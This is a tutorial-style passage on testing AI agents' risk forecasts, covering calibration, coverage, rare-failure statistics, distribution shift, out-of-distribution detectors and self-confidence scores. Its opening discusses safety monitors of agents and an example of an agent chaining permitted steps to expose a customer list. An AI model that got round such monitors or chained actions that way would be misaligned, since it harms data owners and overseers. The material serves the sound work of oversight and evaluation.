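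There is some evidence that a model can notice a risky option and then reject it. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tested agents on harmless requests, Claude 4.5 considered risky options fairly often but seldom took them, possibly because of its safety training. A monitor that raised an alarm every time such a model mentioned a risky option would produce many false alarms.

Checking one action at a time can miss risks that build up. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 12 models and found them weaker at handling risks that develop over a long task than at avoiding clear permission violations. Suppose an agent exports a customer list, makes a folder public and then moves the list into that folder. It may have permission for all three actions and may have had good reasons for the first two. *DreamGuard* carries a compact summary of the run from step to step, so its risk score for the third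 action can take the first two into account.

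## Testing whether the risk figure can be trusted

An agent can update its risk score at every step of a task and still be wrong each time. Before relying on the score, an assessor should compare it with outcomes that the agent did not learn from. For the delivery robot, the assessor would record its forecast for each new cyclist before the cyclist reaches the crossing, then check what the cyclist did.

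### Ten forecasts

Suppose the robot forecasts the chance that each of ten cyclists will fail to yield.

| Forecast | Cyclists | Failed to yield | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 points |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 13 points |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed rates against the forecasts. If the robot is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal, like the one for the 20% forecasts, means the robot underestimated the danger.

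The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the cyclist fails to yield and 0 otherwise. A 60% forecast has a squared difference of 0.16 if the cyclist fails to yield and 0.36 if the cyclist yields. Lower scores are better, and the ten forecasts score 0.125. On average, a forecaster gets its best score by stating the probability it believes.

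Lin and colleagues describe a 1973 result by Allan Murphy that splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate term

0.1253 = 0.0086 − 0.0433 + 0.1600

Miscalibration is the average squared gap in the table. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed rates are from the overall rate of 20%. The base-rate term is 0.2 × 0.8, which no forecaster can change.

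Suppose another robot gives every cyclist a 20% chance of not yielding. Its calibration error on these ten cyclists is zero, but its resolution is also zero, and its Brier score is worse at 0.160. It waits for all ten and loses 70. The robot in the table goes ahead when its forecast is 5%, so it waits for only five cyclists and loses 35. An assessor who looked only at calibration error would choose the robot that loses more.

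### How bins distort calibration error

Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so assessors group similar ones into bins, but errors can cancel within a wide bin. Grouping the ten forecasts into two bins, below and above 50%, reduces the calibration error from 8.5 points to 3.5, and using a single bin reduces it to 0.5.

Narrow bins contain few forecasts, so chance produces gaps between forecast and observed frequencies even when the forecaster is perfect. If ten cyclists each have a true 20% chance of not yielding and the robot forecasts 20% for each, the measured calibration error will average 9.7 points. With 1,000 such cyclists, it would average about 1 point. The 8.5 points in the example are therefore no evidence that the robot is miscalibrated.

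Simeone notes that no choice of bins removes both problems and describes an alternative without bins. The assessor sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and plots a running total of outcomes minus forecasts. The total stays near zero if the robot is calibrated and climbs steadily over any range where the robot underestimates the danger. A statistical test then shows whether the total has moved further from zero than chance would explain.

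With more than two possible outcomes, the usual calibration error covers only the probability of the most likely one, so it could miss that a robot always underestimates the probability of a rare collision. For a long task, the assessor also has to test each stage separately.

If a large enough test finds miscalibration, engineers can often reduce it by adjusting the forecasts with a few parameters fitted to held-out data.

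### Why calibrated predictions support good decisions

If the robot's predictions are perfectly calibrated, minimising the expected loss it calculates from them is the best policy that uses only those predictions. Simeone proves this in general, and the proof is short in the case of the crossing.

Take all the cyclists for whom the robot predicts a probability p of not yielding. A policy that sees only the prediction has no way to tell them apart. Because the predictions are calibrated, a share p of these cyclists will fail to yield. The average loss is therefore 100p if the robot goes and 7 if it waits, exactly as the robot calculates. The action with the lower calculated loss is also better on average for this group, and choosing at random between the two cannot improve on it. The same holds for every value of p, so no policy that sees only the predictions has a lower average loss. ∎

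The proof also shows that the robot's calculated losses will match its actual losses on average, so an operator can use the calculated losses to budget for a fleet.

The result holds only on average because cyclists with the same prediction may differ. Suppose half of them have a 1% chance of not yielding and half have a 17% chance, but the robot predicts 9% for them all. That prediction is calibrated, and the robot's best choice based on it is to wait for every cyclist, with a loss of 7 each time. A robot that could tell the two groups apart would go when it met a safer cyclist and wait for the others, with an average loss of 4.

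Miscalibration matters most near the point where the decision changes. If the robot predicts 60% when the true rate is 50%, it waits either way. If it predicts 5% when the true rate is 10%, it goes and loses 10 on average instead of the 7 it would lose by waiting. An assessor with limited time should therefore test the forecasts around 7% most thoroughly.

### Coverage in each group

To test prediction sets, the assessor counts how often they contain the true outcome. If the robot's 90% sets for arrival times contain the true time in 180 of 200 new encounters, the observed rate is 90%, which matches the stated level.

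| Weather | Encounters | Sets containing the true time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 160 | 154 | 96% |
| Wet | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The overall figure is exactly on target, but in the rain the sets miss about a third of cyclists. With only 40 wet encounters, the true coverage there could be anywhere from about 48% to 79%, still well below 90%.

The assessor should choose groups by where mistakes would do the most harm. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested predictions for jet engines and grouped the results by how much life an engine had left, because maintenance decisions depend on the predictions near the end of that life. For sets of outcomes at the crossing, the most important group is the cyclists who did not yield.

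Checking many small groups creates false alarms. If true coverage is 90% everywhere and an assessor checks 20 groups of 15 encounters, there is a 68% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 73% or less. The assessor should choose the groups before seeing the results, or confirm a bad result with new data.

High coverage can also come from sets that are too wide to use. Lawal and colleagues therefore rank methods by the *Winkler score*. For a 95% interval, this score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. If the robot predicts an arrival time of 3 to 6 seconds and the cyclist arrives after 2.9 seconds, the score is 3 + 40 × 0.1 = 7. An interval from 0 to 20 seconds would contain the true value but score worse, at 20.

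### The rule of three

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. If each trial independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an assessor needs enough trials to make this chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

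| Rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 7% | 42 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At the crossing, seeing 42 cyclists in a row yield would be enough to show that the rate of failing to yield is below the break-even point of 7%. But if a collision caused a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, the break-even rate would be 0.007%, and the assessor would need to see about 43,000 cyclists in a row yield.

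Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does. Even a robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials, which would make it fail the shorter test.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same failure rate, including the future ones that the claim is about. A software update, a new sensor, a different city or a new language model behind the same agent can change that rate. After such a change, the old trials count as evidence only if someone can show that the change did not affect the failures in question.

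Even without any change, the trials support a claim only about the conditions in which they took place. If 2,990 of 3,000 failure-free trials were on dry days and ten were in the rain, those ten cannot rule out a 25% failure rate in the rain.

### Simulation and stress testing

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight and repeat them all after every update. But 3,000 simulated encounters with no failures only put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator. The result doesn't cover dangers the simulator leaves out, such as cyclists slipping on wet leaves.

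Stress testing concentrates on situations where failures are likely. Suppose the robot can fail only when a cyclist appears from behind a parked van, which happens in 1 encounter in 100. If the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10 of those encounters, its overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The assessor can show this with 29 failure-free trials of that situation instead of 3,000 ordinary ones. This relies on the 1 in 100 figure and on the assumption that the robot never fails in other encounters, so the assessor needs separate evidence for both.

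Stress tests are also useful without such figures, because engineers can fix the failures they find. But ten failures in a deliberate search for dangerous cases do not show how often the robot will fail in normal use.

### Performance outside the training data

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in Boston in winter. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for snow. In general, though, a model's uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ from its training data.

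Lawal and colleagues measured how badly such estimates can fail by testing 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. In the easiest test, the new cases came from the same conditions as the training data. In the intermediate test, the new cases and the training data had overlapping conditions, but in different proportions. In the hardest test, the models had to predict, for example, a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours after training on the cooler ones.

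Under familiar conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. In the hardest test, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, and no method was consistently best.

The methods failed in different ways. Models built from decision trees gave the same intervals no matter how far a new case was from the training data. Ensembles correctly ranked predictions by the size of their errors but made the intervals too narrow. Some Gaussian processes reached full coverage, but their intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values.

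The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and abstains if too few do. It stayed close to 95% coverage on the cases it answered, but abstained on 85% of cases in the hardest test. When predicting the strength of concrete older than its training samples, it answered only a few cases, and its predicted ranges contained the true strength in 67% of those.

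Abstaining is right when there is no relevant evidence, but the method cannot always tell when this is the case. One dataset came from an air-quality sensor used through its first winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. However, cold weather and ageing had changed what the same readings meant, and a method that compares only inputs cannot detect this.

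More tuning on familiar data did not reliably help, since improvements under the training conditions had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements in the hardest test. The tests used ordinary prediction problems instead of agents, with at most 3,000 training examples each, so the exact figures may not carry over to a robot. The tests still show that good results under familiar conditions are weak evidence of good results under unfamiliar ones.

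Some methods partly correct for distribution shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates on new data without known answers by using the model's own guesses as labels. On image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) adds a second model trained to predict the first one's failures.

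### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many designers add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors don't measure this difference. Some check whether a classifier is unsure which label to choose, but a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog and be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat.

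Li and colleagues tested detectors of this kind on 14 image classifiers. They set the alarm so that 95% of familiar images did not trigger it. On average, over 60% of unfamiliar images did not trigger it either.

Other detectors check whether the classifier's internal features for an image are far from those of its training images. One network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require telling cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. The detector rated a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained classes only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

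Ensembles do not reliably detect new inputs either. As familiar data accumulate, uncertainty about the model shrinks, which weakens the signal that an input is new. Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection in most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Adding a separate "none of the above" label worked only when the odd images in training resembled those in the test. Larger models trained on more varied data did better but still made errors.

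Suppose a detector catches 40% of unfamiliar encounters and raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones, and that 1 encounter in 100 is unfamiliar. Only about 7% of its alarms will be correct, though an alarm is still a reason to slow down. If there is no alarm, the chance that an encounter is unfamiliar falls only from 1% to 0.6%, which is hardly a reason to go faster.

Where possible, the operator should also compare recent predictions with what happened. This can reveal changes that leave the inputs looking normal, like the one in the air-quality sensor.

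### Outcomes missing from the model

All these tests score the robot on outcomes that somebody thought to record, so they would not reveal an outcome that the model leaves out, such as a cyclist swerving into a pedestrian.

Gansch and Adee (2020) call this *ontological uncertainty* in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They imagine astronomers who model a universe with two planets and predict their orbits well for years. Then the planets move in a way that the model cannot explain, because there is a third planet. More measurements would have made the astronomers surer of the two planets' masses, but not of whether a third existed.

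Gansch and Adee doubt that designers can handle surprises by building in more tolerance for error, since designers can only prepare for things they know about. They recommend monitoring the system after release and updating it when something unexpected happens. Designers can also reduce the number of surprises by limiting where the system operates, for example to one neighbourhood.

An operator can estimate how often surprises will occur by using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If reviewers of 1,000 encounters find four kinds of event that happened only once, the chance that the next encounter brings a new kind is about 0.4%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that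 reviewers would notice a new kind of event. It doesn't show what the event would be or how much harm it would do.

### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Two identical risk figures can deserve different levels of trust. The risk analyst Terje Aven argues that a probability should come with a rating of the knowledge behind it. In a scheme that he and Roger Flage published in 2009, that knowledge is weak if any of these conditions holds:

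- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Relevant data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- The phenomena are poorly understood, or the models predict them badly.

Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the models are known to predict well. It is weaker if any of these conditions isn't met.

At the crossing, an expected loss of 5.1 estimated from 1,000 encounters might warrant a "strong" rating if the robot will face the same mix of cyclists and weather. If all 1,000 encounters were on dry days and it is now raining, the figure is still 5.1 but the rating should be "weak".

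The posterior is equally wide in both cases, so its width doesn't show the difference in how much the robot knows.

Aven also recommends assessing how likely each assumption is to be wrong and how much the risk would change if it were. This is more useful than a single rating because it shows which assumptions to investigate. However, the ratings are still judgments, and an operator who wants to deploy a robot has a reason to rate the assumptions too favorably.

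Assa suggests that institutions use two standards for relying on a risk claim. Certification, board approval and reports to regulators need knowledge strong enough to give assurance. A "working commitment" needs less evidence and can justify monitoring, stress tests or temporary restrictions. An operator could therefore keep robots off wet roads after a few worrying encounters, without proving that rain is dangerous. Assa also recommends a separate audit record of risks that nobody has properly checked.

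### Machine self-confidence

In Aven's scheme, people judge the evidence behind a figure. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent assess its own competence before it starts a task. The paper's framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), has five factors.

| Factor | General question | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
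| Alignment with the user's intent | Has the agent understood the task? | Does a loss of 7 reflect how much the operator minds a delay? |
| Model quality | Do the model's predictions match what happens? | Do cyclists yield as often as predicted? |
| Solver quality | Are the planner's shortcuts good enough? | Would a longer search change the decision? |
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results acceptable? | Is a safe crossing within a minute probable enough? |
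| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Has the robot crossed here in the rain? |

The separate scores can indicate different remedies. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery vehicle must reach its destination on time without being captured. If it understands the supervisor's wishes perfectly but has never done the task, it should score high on alignment and low on experience. If the supervisor adds a distant stop or shortens the deadline, the outcome score should fall, even though the vehicle is no less capable. Giving the planner more computing time should raise the solver score.

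The agent assesses outcomes by simulating the task many times and comparing the whole range of results, not just the average, with a standard set by the evaluator.

Israelsen and colleagues work out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail, and consider alignment and experience harder to define. This gap matters because the simulations use the agent's own model. A robot that has learned only from dry days could simulate a thousand safe crossings in the rain and report high confidence in the outcome. A good measure of model quality might catch this error, but it would have the same problems in unfamiliar conditions as any other detector. Self-confidence scores can help an operator decide which robot to send, but they need the same outside tests as the risk figure.

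### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Events happen more often than forecast at most probability levels | Overconfidence, or changed conditions | Recalibrate on recent data |
| Calibration error is near zero but forecasts hardly vary | The model predicts little more than the base rate | Check resolution and look for better inputs |
| Calibration error depends heavily on the bins | Too few forecasts, or errors that cancel | Collect more data and plot the running total |
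| Coverage is on target overall but low in one group | Calibration pooled groups that differ | Calibrate each group separately |
| Coverage is high but the agent rarely acts | Prediction sets are too wide | Compare Winkler scores |
| Failures begin soon after an update | Earlier trials no longer apply | Restart the count of failure-free trials |
| Errors rise but the detector stays silent | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | Compare recent predictions with results |
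| Ensemble members agree on wrong answers | They share a flaw or lack the same information | Test them on cases with known answers |
| Reviewers find events that fit no category | An outcome is missing from the model | Restrict use, add the outcome and recalculate the risk |
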